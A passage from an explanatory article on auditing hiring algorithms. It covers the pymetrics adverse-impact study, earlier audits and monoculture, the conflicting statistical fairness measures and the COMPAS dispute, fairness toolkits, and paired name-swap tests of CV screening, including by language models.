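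In the 82 flagged positions, the gap between Black applicants and the most-selected group averaged about 29 percentage points (11,513 missing recommendations divided by 39,986 applications). The pooled gap between Black and white applicants was less than six points. Closing the gaps in those 82 positions would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants to about 60%, slightly above the white rate.

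In the published figures, pooling seems to hide disparities in single jobs more by dilution than by cancellation. Three-quarters of Black applicants' applications went to positions that the researchers did not flag, and these raised the average. Stanford HAI illustrates cancellation with an imagined tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns offset each other. In the actual data, only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so no matching set of jobs had severe gaps in the other direction.

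Averages by occupation also hid disparities in single jobs. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, above the 0.8 threshold, although 16.7% of the positions tested had adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only category where the average fell below 0.8 for Black and Asian applicants, and it had just eight and ten testable positions for those groups, respectively.

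Adverse impact by sex was much less common, with 17 positions flagged for women and one for men. When the researchers combined race and sex, however, 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group. Part of the increase over the 25.9% for all Black applicants probably comes from comparing each group with the most-selected group, whose selection rate tends to rise when people are divided into more groups.

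US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues call relying on pooled results alone an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of the guidelines. They give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still recommend men and women at the same overall rate. Their argument is persuasive when applied to employers, because employers fill particular jobs. But many jobs have too few applicants to test separately, and more than half of the positions studied have too few Black applicants.

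The results are uncertain, partly because most applicants had not reported their race, which could bias the ratios in either direction. The researchers expect that they undercounted the harm because they missed affected applicants and could not test many positions, and this is plausible for the totals. The true ratio may also be above 0.8 even where the gap is statistically significant, as in the earlier example of 1,000 applicants.

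Many applicants were outside the United States. Only 16% listed the United States as their country of residence, more than half listed no country, and the most common city was London. American law may not cover some of the flagged positions, and the American racial categories may have fit some applicants poorly.

The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance, so they could not say whether an employer could justify a gap as a business necessity, or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. They also did not know whom the employers hired. The results concern one vendor's game-based tests up to 2022 and may not hold for tools that read CVs or for newer models.

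Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2026) that the cause of the gaps is unknown. His co-author Sarah Bana guesses in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026) that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game uses popping balloons to measure risk tolerance, and Bana notes that someone near the poverty line may have good reason to avoid risks that a richer player would take. She also suspects that the models learned from a group of employees that was not very diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

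### Why earlier audits were reassuring

Before this study, pymetrics could cite several favourable assessments. Its own researchers had examined models that screened about 400,000 candidates for 60 jobs at 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across jobs. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have been below 0.8, so even these figures were consistent with the kind of disparity that Bommasani and colleagues later reported.

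Wilson and colleagues examined pymetrics' procedures, not its results. In the summer of 2020, they inspected the source code and the records of seven completed client projects, including the full data for one. They confirmed that the code calculated the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data on example employees. A data scientist could in principle have uploaded an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

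Pymetrics paid for this audit through a grant to the auditors' university before it received the findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, although the outside auditors controlled the tests and the results.

Wilson and colleagues audited only the tests that pymetrics ran before releasing a model. They warned that the players used for those tests might not resemble the people who later applied. For example, a model could treat Black and white players alike in a large international sample and still produce a gap between Black and white applicants for a trading job in London. They thought retesting models on real applicants was a reasonable safeguard, but they had agreed not to audit that retesting.

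In a white paper for customers, pymetrics (2023) described making "frequent checks" on deployed models because the applicant pool can strongly affect the results. According to Wilson and colleagues, the company said it would withdraw and replace any model that failed. Bommasani and colleagues did not observe how pymetrics developed its models, so it is unclear whether the company missed the disparities, found them late or judged them by a different standard.

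The auditing firm BABL AI made a third assessment. Its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers applications from 2022, the last year in the study's data, to employers with a presence in New York City. The impact ratios pooled across jobs and employers were 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, close to the pooled ratios in the later study.

BABL AI gave pymetrics a "PASS" on disparate impact, which meant it judged the company's testing sufficient and the reported results free of material errors. The company had calculated those results itself, and BABL AI said explicitly that it did not certify the model as "bias-free".

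All these assessments could therefore be accurate. The code could apply the four-fifths rule correctly to a test group, and the pooled results could pass it, while real applicants to particular jobs faced large disparities.

The most recent of these audits has the same limitation. In data from 2024, Black applicants had the highest pooled selection rate, 59.0%, and Asian applicants had a ratio of 0.914. The calculation left out 317,513 people of unknown race, about two-thirds of the total. Black applicants' pooled results have improved since 2022, but the published figures do not show whether the disparities in single jobs remain. Even so, pymetrics' guide to the audit for candidates, *Understanding Your Assessment*, says the results "indicate that our assessments are fair".

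Harver, which has owned pymetrics since 2022, did not respond to a request for comment on the study (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

### When the same people are rejected everywhere

Testing each job separately still misses another possible harm, which is the same people being passed over by every employer. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the same two employers, and each employer's tool recommends 50 people from each group. Every impact ratio is 1.0. If the two tools' recommendations are independent, about 25 people in each group will get no recommendation. If both employers use the same scores, 50 will. The ratios are the same in both cases because they depend only on how many people each tool recommends from each group, not on which people.

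Bommasani, Creel and colleagues had earlier raised this concern in *Picking on the Same Person* about what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same system or systems with shared components. Hiring is an obvious place to look for it, since by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used HireVue.

Pymetrics stores the results of applicants' games and reuses them for 330 days, including when they apply to other employers. Different employers' models usually weigh those results differently, but 42 models served more than one company, and an applicant scored twice by the same model would get the same score both times. This was rare, so the main concern is that different models may still favour the same people.

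To measure this, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often applicants would fail everywhere if each decision were independent. For someone who applies to $k$ positions with selection rates $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the probability is

$$P(\text{no recommendations}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_k)$$

If four positions each independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate in the data, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected every time. The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. That 4% is very few people, because only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions and 84% applied to just one. But at every number of applications, more people were rejected every time than would be if the decisions were independent, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

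A shared vendor might explain why some people were rejected everywhere, but so might real differences between applicants. Someone poorly qualified for a type of work could be rejected by every employer even if the employers had no connection to one another. The researchers acknowledge that, without a measure of applicant quality, they cannot predict whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

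They tried to support their explanation with data from an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. However, the experiment is a weak comparison because its applications were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, which is one of the main reasons separate employers might reject the same person.

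A simulation provides better evidence. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran its models on a random sample of past applicants, giving results for 939 people and 495 models. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models, so nobody in the sample was a poor match for every job.

Nobody would apply for all 495 jobs, since many would be in the wrong field or country. The researchers therefore limited each person to models that had also assessed people who applied to the same jobs as that person. Under this restriction, applicants had to apply to 25 positions before the chance of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation would only have put them in the pool that a recruiter might consider.

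## Why different fairness measures give different verdicts

The impact ratio does not measure whether the people a tool recommends could do the job. An auditor who knows which people are qualified can calculate several other fairness measures, and a tool may pass some and fail others. If the share of qualified people differs between groups, no tool can pass them all.

### Choosing a measure and reducing the disparity

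In the standard fair-ML strategy, as Fazelpour and Danks describe it, developers first choose a fairness measure and use it to calculate how biased a model's output is. They then try to reduce the measured bias. They can alter the historical data before training the model, as Feldman and colleagues did, or make the learning algorithm optimise for the fairness measure as well as for accuracy.

Fazelpour and Danks say that withholding each applicant's group from the model almost never works, because other inputs can stand in for the group, as home postcodes do for race in the United States. Many methods that do reduce a disparity need the group data.

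A model built to equalise selection rates across groups will recommend different people from one built to equalise error rates. Fazelpour and Danks sort fairness measures into statistical, individual and causal families. Statistical measures, which compare rates between groups, are the most common.

### Five statistical measures

Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool knows which of the 1,000 applicants are qualified, although in practice this information is rarely complete or reliable. In group A, 300 of the 600 applicants are qualified, a base rate of 50%, compared with 140 of the 400 in group B, a base rate of 35%.

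| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 240 | 112 |
| Qualified but not recommended | 60 | 28 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 60 | 40 |
| Unqualified and not recommended | 240 | 220 |

Let $Y = 1$ mean that an applicant is qualified, let $\hat Y = 1$ mean that the tool recommends them, and let $G$ be their group. Four common measures compare the following rates.

| Measure | Rate that should be equal across groups | Group A | Group B |
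|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Selection rate, $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid G)$ | 50% | 38% |
| Equal true-positive rates | Share of qualified people recommended, $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 1, G)$ | 80% | 80% |
| Equal false-positive rates | Share of unqualified people recommended, $P(\hat Y = 1 \mid Y = 0, G)$ | 20% | 15% |
| Equal predictive value | Share of recommended people who are qualified, $P(Y = 1 \mid \hat Y = 1, G)$ | 80% | 74% |

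Statistical parity rests on the moral idea that a benefit such as a job should reach the same share of each group. It will appeal to an auditor who thinks that the groups are equally able, or that any difference in their qualifications results from injustice. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that even an all-knowing tool would violate statistical parity when base rates differ. A tool that recommended every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50% of group A and 35% of group B, giving an impact ratio of 0.70, lower than the 0.76 of the tool that makes mistakes.

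Equal true-positive rates mean that a qualified person has the same chance of being recommended in either group. The hiring tool meets this standard exactly. Equal false-positive rates apply the same standard to unqualified people, on the principle that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike. In hiring, false positives are undeserved benefits, and group A gets more of them. In criminal justice, where a positive prediction may mean jail, a false positive is the more serious harm to the person.

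Equal predictive value means that a recommendation is equally good evidence in both groups that an applicant is qualified. Here, four in five of the recommended applicants from group A are qualified, but only about three in four from group B. A recruiter who noticed this difference might trust the tool less when it recommends someone from group B.

Calibration applies the same idea to scores. If the tool gives each applicant a score $S$ that is meant to be the probability of being qualified, then for every score $s$ and every group $g$,

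$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = s, G = g) = s$$

For instance, 70% of the applicants in each group, A and B, who have a score of 0.7 should turn out to be qualified.

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria, including equal overall error rates. The hiring tool misjudges 20% of group A and 17% of group B, so by that criterion it works slightly better for group B.

### Individual and causal measures

An auditor using an individual measure compares people instead of groups. The idea goes back to Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike. In the usual formula, $M(x)$ is the tool's output for applicant $x$, $D$ is the distance between two outputs, and $d$ is how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the job:

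$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le d(x, x')$$

Similarity-based fairness measures require that two applicants who are nearly the same for the purposes of the job get nearly the same output. To define $d$, the distance between two applicants, someone has to decide whether a three-year career break makes them relevantly different. Fazelpour and Danks say that the lack of a general answer to such questions keeps these measures from wide use.

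Causal measures start from the view that discrimination is a matter of why someone got a result. The best known is counterfactual fairness, which Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang, in *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning*, review alongside several others. For an applicant from group B with characteristics $x$,

$$P(\hat Y_{G=A} = 1 \mid X = x, G = B) = P(\hat Y_{G=B} = 1 \mid X = x, G = B)$$

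where $\hat Y_{G=A}$ is the result that the same person would have got as a member of group A. This is a strict standard. As *Fairness and Machine Fairness* points out, a prediction fails it if any of the variables behind the prediction is sensitive to the protected characteristic. If being a woman makes a career break more likely, and the tool marks applicants down for breaks, the tool fails.

A less strict version treats only some causal routes as unfair. An auditor might object when sex affects the score through career breaks but accept it when sex affects the score through the applicant's choice of degree. Someone has to decide which routes are acceptable, and the auditor needs a correct causal model. Criscuolo and colleagues note that several causal models can fit the same data equally well, so two auditors with the same records could reach different verdicts.

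Auditors can use causal measures to find problems that statistical parity misses. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the effects cancel and the selection rates match. He proposes calculating how much each feature contributed to each person's result, then training a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently.

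### Why the statistical measures conflict

Suppose the employer wants to close the gap in selection rates by recommending 200 people, half of group B. Only 140 members of group B are qualified. Even if the tool found all of them, the other 60 recommendations would go to unqualified people, so the predictive value for group B could not exceed 70%, compared with 80% for group A.

The employer could aim for other kinds of equality instead. The table shows what each would mean for group B if the tool's results for group A stayed the same.

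| Aim | Group B recommended | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Predictive value | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 152 | 80% | 15% | 74% | 0.76 |
| Match both of group A's error rates | 164 | 80% | 20% | 68% | 0.82 |
| Match group A's true-positive rate and predictive value | 140 | 80% | 11% | 80% | 0.70 |
| Match group A's selection rate, at best | 200 | 100% | 23% | 70% | 1.00 |

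Matching the error rates across the groups would raise the tool's impact ratio above the four-fifths threshold, but only because the tool would recommend 12 more unqualified people from group B. Matching the predictive value instead would lower the ratio to 0.70.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind these results. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. Write FPR for the false-positive rate, FNR for the false-negative rate (the share of qualified people whom the tool misses) and PPV for the predictive value. The tool recommends $pN(1 - \text{FNR})$ qualified people and $(1-p)N \cdot \text{FPR}$ unqualified ones. By the definition of predictive value, the unqualified and qualified people among those recommended are in the ratio $(1 - \text{PPV})$ to $\text{PPV}$, so

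$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

For group A, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, only $p/(1-p)$ differs on the right side of the equation, so the false-positive rates must differ. The only exception is a predictive value of 100%, when both false-positive rates are zero.

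Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their three conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that the same holds for unqualified people. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates.

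The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it. Let $x$ be the average score of unqualified people and $y$ the average score of qualified people, the same in both groups. For a group with base rate $p$,

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p$$

In the example, group A gives $0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5$ and group B gives $0.65x + 0.35y = 0.35$. The only solution to both is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have other solutions. For example, the tool could give everyone the base rate as a score, but no employer could use that to choose between applicants.

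Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates between groups. The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to a recruiter's judgement as much as to a model.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that calibration and equal error rates are compatible, so the theorem is narrower than some summaries suggest. For example, a tool might give members of group A a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and members of group B a score of 0.68 or 0.12. With the numbers of people in the second row of the table above, both sets of scores are calibrated. A cut-off of 0.5 then produces a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups. But qualified people have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.57 in group B, so the tool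 still fails one of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. The predictive values also differ between the groups.

A model can stay calibrated while equalising just one of the average scores. But this essentially means randomising some of an existing model's predictions, according to *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, and few applicants would accept a random score for the sake of fairness.

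### The COMPAS dispute

These results came from an argument about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. It scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime from 137 questions, none about race. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were about twice as likely to have a low-risk label.

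Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

Chouldechova analysed ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants whom COMPAS scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. She confirmed both sides' main figures. The scores were roughly calibrated, and predictive values were roughly equal for the two groups at any cut-off of 4 or more on the ten-point scale. Error rates were unequal across the whole range of cut-offs, including the 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

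In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. By Chouldechova's identity, if the two groups had equal predictive values and equal false-negative rates, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would still have to be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Northpointe could not have removed the disparity that ProPublica reported without giving up the equality that it cited in its defence, unless its predictions had been perfect. (The recorded reoffending rates may themselves be biased, since they depend on whom the police arrest.)

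Chouldechova did not conclude that the disparity was harmless. Suppose a high-risk label adds two years to a sentence, and the false-positive rates are 40% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants. Among defendants who would never have reoffended, Black defendants would then serve 0.4 years longer on average than white defendants, which harms them whatever the predictive values are.

### Which measures bear on fairness

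Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were measuring different things. Northpointe's measure, equal predictive value, concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, while ProPublica's concerns what the judge should do with the scores. Because fairness usually concerns actions, Hellman considers equal predictive value a poor measure of it.

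Hellman only partly sides with ProPublica. She prefers to compare the ratio of false-positive to false-negative rates, since a difference may mean that the tool errs toward caution for one group and leniency for the other. In the hiring example, the ratio is 1.0 for group A and 0.77 for group B. Hellman would treat this difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, perhaps because the data are biased or the tool compounds an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in itself.

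Belief and action are harder to separate than her argument implies. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if the same score means different things in two groups, a decision-maker has a clear incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group. A recruiter who discounts recommendations of candidates from group B would be acting on a belief, and this would harm qualified members of that group.

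Hedden reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that no statistical criterion except perhaps calibration is necessary for fairness. In his example, two rooms each hold 100 people, and each person has a coin marked with its chance of landing heads. In the first room, half the coins have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance. In the second, half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. The best possible predictor reads the mark and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. It ignores which room a person is in, and it is hard to call it unfair. Yet among people whose coins land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second.

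With the numbers Hedden uses in his example of coins in two rooms, the predictor violates every fairness criterion he considers except calibration. The violations arise because the coins in the second room are harder to predict, not because of different base rates, which are 50% in both rooms. Hedden allows that violations may still be evidence of unfairness, and he is assessing predictions, not the decisions that people base on them.

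His argument has critics on both sides. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but argues that some may be necessary for many of today's automated decision systems. One difference is that the mark on a coin contains everything there is to know about its chances, while a hiring tool may have much more information about the abilities of one group than another. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that even calibration is unnecessary, because people do not regard ordinary hiring decisions as unfairly biased merely because they lack it.

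*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that calibration is also a weak guarantee of fairness. A bank that wanted to avoid lending to minorities could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. The scores could be perfectly calibrated, and the bank would still turn away creditworthy people who lived in high-risk areas. The hiring tool could similarly give all 400 members of group B a score of 0.35. That score would be calibrated, since 35% of them are qualified, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the tool would reject all 140 qualified people.

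Corbett-Davies and Goel are just as critical of comparing error rates, because of a statistical problem called infra-marginality. An error rate is an average over everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off, so it depends on how risk is spread within the group. It can therefore differ between groups even if the decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard, as in the coin example, where the predictor uses the same 50% cut-off in both rooms. Forcing the error rates to match would mean deliberately misclassifying some people, which could hurt members of both groups.

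Some researchers recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one cut-off to everyone. This may require using a protected characteristic, such as sex. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex will overestimate women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted sex-specific tools for this reason.

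Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge several limits of this approach. Its fairness depends on accurate estimates, which biased records can prevent. They also accept that different cut-offs may sometimes be justified, for example if a bank's lending could improve the long-run distribution of wealth. Auditors face a further problem, because they can easily count outcomes by group but cannot observe each person's true risk. In a longer version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) nevertheless criticize formal definitions more sharply. They find that following these definitions typically leads to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal under consideration.

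Kasy (2024) objects in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests. Under these definitions, bias is a departure from maximum profit, so an employer that picks the most profitable applicants counts as unbiased no matter how badly a disadvantaged group does. Kasy would rather study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

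The statistician Andrew Gelman also wants to focus on outcomes. In *The Limits of Ethical AI* (2025), a blog post about a model for detecting welfare fraud, he suggests giving each good or bad outcome a value, maximising the total, and compensating people whom the model misclassifies. He does not object to measuring disparities but advises against calling the measures "fairness". He attributes the contradictions between definitions to a false intuition that every disparity could be zero at once. One commenter replied that a single total would hide the trade-offs, which should be explicit.

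Gelman's advice on wording would suit audit reports. All these authors could accept the statement that the hiring tool's true-positive rates are equal and its selection rates are not, but calling the tool "fair" would commit the auditor to one side of an unresolved argument.

### How toolkits guide the choice

Software toolkits can calculate many of these measures at once. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, present a free toolkit that they built at the University of Chicago. The user uploads a table of predictions, outcomes and group memberships, then picks a reference group. For each measure, Aequitas divides a group's rate by the reference group's rate and passes the result if it lies within a tolerance $\tau$:

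$$\tau \le \frac{\text{rate for the group}}{\text{rate for the reference group}} \le \frac{1}{\tau}$$

If we set $\tau$ to 0.8, following the four-fifths rule, the acceptable range is 0.8 to 1.25. The formula gives these results for the hiring tool, with group A as the reference.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 0.76 | Fail |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | Pass |
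| False-positive rate | 20% | 15% | 0.77 | Fail |
| Predictive value | 80% | 74% | 0.92 | Pass |
| False discovery rate (share of recommended people who are unqualified) | 20% | 26% | 1.32 | Fail |
| False omission rate (share of rejected people who are qualified) | 20% | 11% | 0.56 | Fail |

Predictive value and the false discovery rate always add up to 100%, so they contain the same information, but one passes and the other fails. The false omission rate fails because the tool's rejections are more often mistaken in group A, while the selection rate fails because group B gets fewer recommendations. An auditor could use this table to argue that the tool disadvantages either group.

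Early users of Aequitas complained that it had too many measures and no guidance on linking them to a real problem. Saleiro and colleagues therefore worked with policymakers on a "fairness tree", a flowchart that leads from questions about the project to a measure. The main question is whether the intervention helps people or hurts them. If it is punitive, such as an inspection that may lead to a fine, the tree leads to measures of false positives, because the worst mistake is to punish someone wrongly. If it is assistive, such as housing support, the tree leads to measures of false negatives, because the worst mistake is to overlook someone in need.

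Saleiro and colleagues used the fairness tree to audit a model that a large US city planned to use. The model would choose 150 people for help in staying out of jail, from about 400,000 who had repeated contact with the criminal justice system. Because the model was for giving help and there were few places, they chose the false omission rate as their measure. It was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people, and they concluded that the model was biased because it missed Black people 1.6 times as often. But the model also selected Black people at twice the rate of white people, so it favoured them by statistical parity.

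The false omission rate was a poor choice here. With only 150 places, nearly everyone who was going to reoffend would go without help, whoever was selected. The model selected 0.055% of Black people and 0.028% of white people, too few to change the share of future reoffenders among the rest by much. The two groups' false omission rates therefore differed by about two percentage points almost entirely because their base rates differed, and no other choice of 150 people could have closed the gap.

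The measure was more informative at an HIV clinic that could offer extra support to 10% of its patients. Saleiro and colleagues compared a model for predicting who would drop out of care with rules based on clinicians' judgement. The model lowered the false omission rate from 10.7% to 8.6% for white patients and from 7.7% to 7.2% for Black patients, so it missed fewer people in both groups and narrowed the gap. It also missed fewer men and fewer women, although the rate for men was still about 1.6 times the rate for women. Comparing a tool with the practice it would replace helps an employer or clinic decide whether to adopt it, because a pass or fail result alone doesn't show whether the tool would be an improvement.

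The tree cannot settle every case, because people may disagree about whether an intervention helps or hurts. For a model that flagged police officers for extra training or counselling, Saleiro and colleagues examined both kinds of error. Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?* introduces a later interactive version, in which users who cannot answer a question follow both branches to the end and then pick the definition they prefer. Criscuolo and colleagues have since proposed a tree that also includes causal measures. Such trees make the value judgement easier to see but do not remove the need for someone to make it.

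*Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023), a German-language overview, recommends Aequitas for outside auditors, who need only the predictions and the true outcomes to use it. It considers IBM's AI Fairness 360 better suited to developers, because the toolkit covers both measuring disparities and reducing them by changing the data or the model.

The choice of toolkit can affect the verdict. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders (2024) trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, using the Adult data set, a standard collection of 1994 US census records. They then applied the measures and thresholds from the online demonstrations of Aequitas and AI Fairness 360, and the impact ratio that New York City requires.

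All three methods flagged a disparity in how often the model predicted a high income for women. The results for race were less consistent. AI Fairness 360 found no bias when it subtracted one group's selection rate from the other's (a gap of 7 percentage points), but it did find bias when it divided the same rates (a ratio of 1.56). These figures imply rates of about 20% for white people and 13% for everyone else. AI Fairness 360 found no racial bias in error rates, but Aequitas failed the model on false-positive rates, with a ratio of 0.7. At least some of the disagreement therefore came from arithmetic and thresholds rather than competing ideas of fairness.

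Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that such tools are inadequate and may validate unfair systems. Two of the three work for Eticas, an auditing firm that offers its own method as the alternative. This experiment does not really support the claim that the tools validate unfair systems, since every tool flagged at least one problem with the model. Their argument about base rates is stronger. In the data, the share of men with a high income was 19 percentage points above the share of women. A model that reproduces this gap fails tests that compare selection rates, while a model that closes it must make different errors for men and women, so it fails tests that compare error rates. An auditor who runs every test in the toolkit can therefore expect at least one failure, and an auditor who wants a pass can probably find a test that the model passes.

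## Testing a tool by changing only a person's group

The measures described so far require records of real applicants, and most also require data on who was qualified. An auditor who has neither can still run a paired test by submitting cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as the name on a CV, and comparing the results. The method suits general language models because they come with no selection records, even though any employer could use them to screen CVs.

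A paired test is narrower than the impact ratio because it detects only different treatment of people who are otherwise alike. It therefore bears more on disparate treatment than on disparate impact. If the hiring tool marks applicants down for career breaks, it will mark down the same CV equally under a man's name and a woman's, so the test will show no gap even if far more women than men have taken breaks. Duke Power's diploma requirement would also have passed, since it kept out anyone without a diploma.

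### Field experiments with fictitious applicants

Mökander notes that social scientists have used such tests since the 1950s, mostly to study discrimination that is hard to observe directly. In some labour-market studies, researchers sent pairs of trained actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same job. Critics objected that two actors are never quite alike and that the actors knew the purpose of the study. Sending written applications instead largely avoids both problems.

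In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They picked distinctively Black and white first names from Massachusetts birth certificates, asked 30 people about each name, and dropped names such as Jerome that many people did not associate with the expected race. They assigned the remaining names to résumés at random. Applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience did.

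Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment, sending more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. For each entry-level job, they sent four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Bommasani and colleagues later used this experiment as a comparison for pymetrics.

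That gap implies an impact ratio of about 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. But Kline and colleagues explain that an employer whose decision depends on an applicant's perceived race commits disparate treatment, however small the gap. They add that it is unclear whether a court would accept such statistics as enough proof. The average also hid large differences between companies. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers could identify 23 companies as discriminating, expecting at most 5% of them to be wrongly identified. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

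### Running the test on a language model

Suppose an employer wants to use a language model to score or rank CVs. The auditor takes realistic CVs and vacancies and replaces the names on the CVs with names from each group. Every CV should appear equally often under each group's names. In one part of *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The researchers then found that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

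The auditor then submits the cases with the prompt and settings that the employer will use. A language model's answer can vary between runs and may depend on the order of the candidates, so the auditor repeats each comparison and swaps the order. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) ran every comparison 20 times, with the test candidate first in half of them.

For scores, the auditor subtracts one from the other within each pair and averages the differences. With $n$ pairs,

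$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_{iA} - s_{iB}\right), \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\text{SD}(d)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_{iA}$ is the score of CV $i$ under a group A name and $\text{SD}(d)$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive, because the quality of the CV cancels out. Suppose scores vary between CVs with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of only 3. With 500 pairs, a mean gap of one point is about 7.5 standard errors. With 500 unrelated CVs in each group, the same gap would be only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be chance.

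For yes-or-no decisions, only the pairs with different answers reveal anything about the gap. If $b$ pairs favour group A and $c$ favour group B, the gap in selection rates is $(b-c)/n$, and McNemar's test checks whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would explain:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. But pairs built from the same CV or vacancy are not independent, so the auditor should also calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole vacancies, or whatever else the pairs share.

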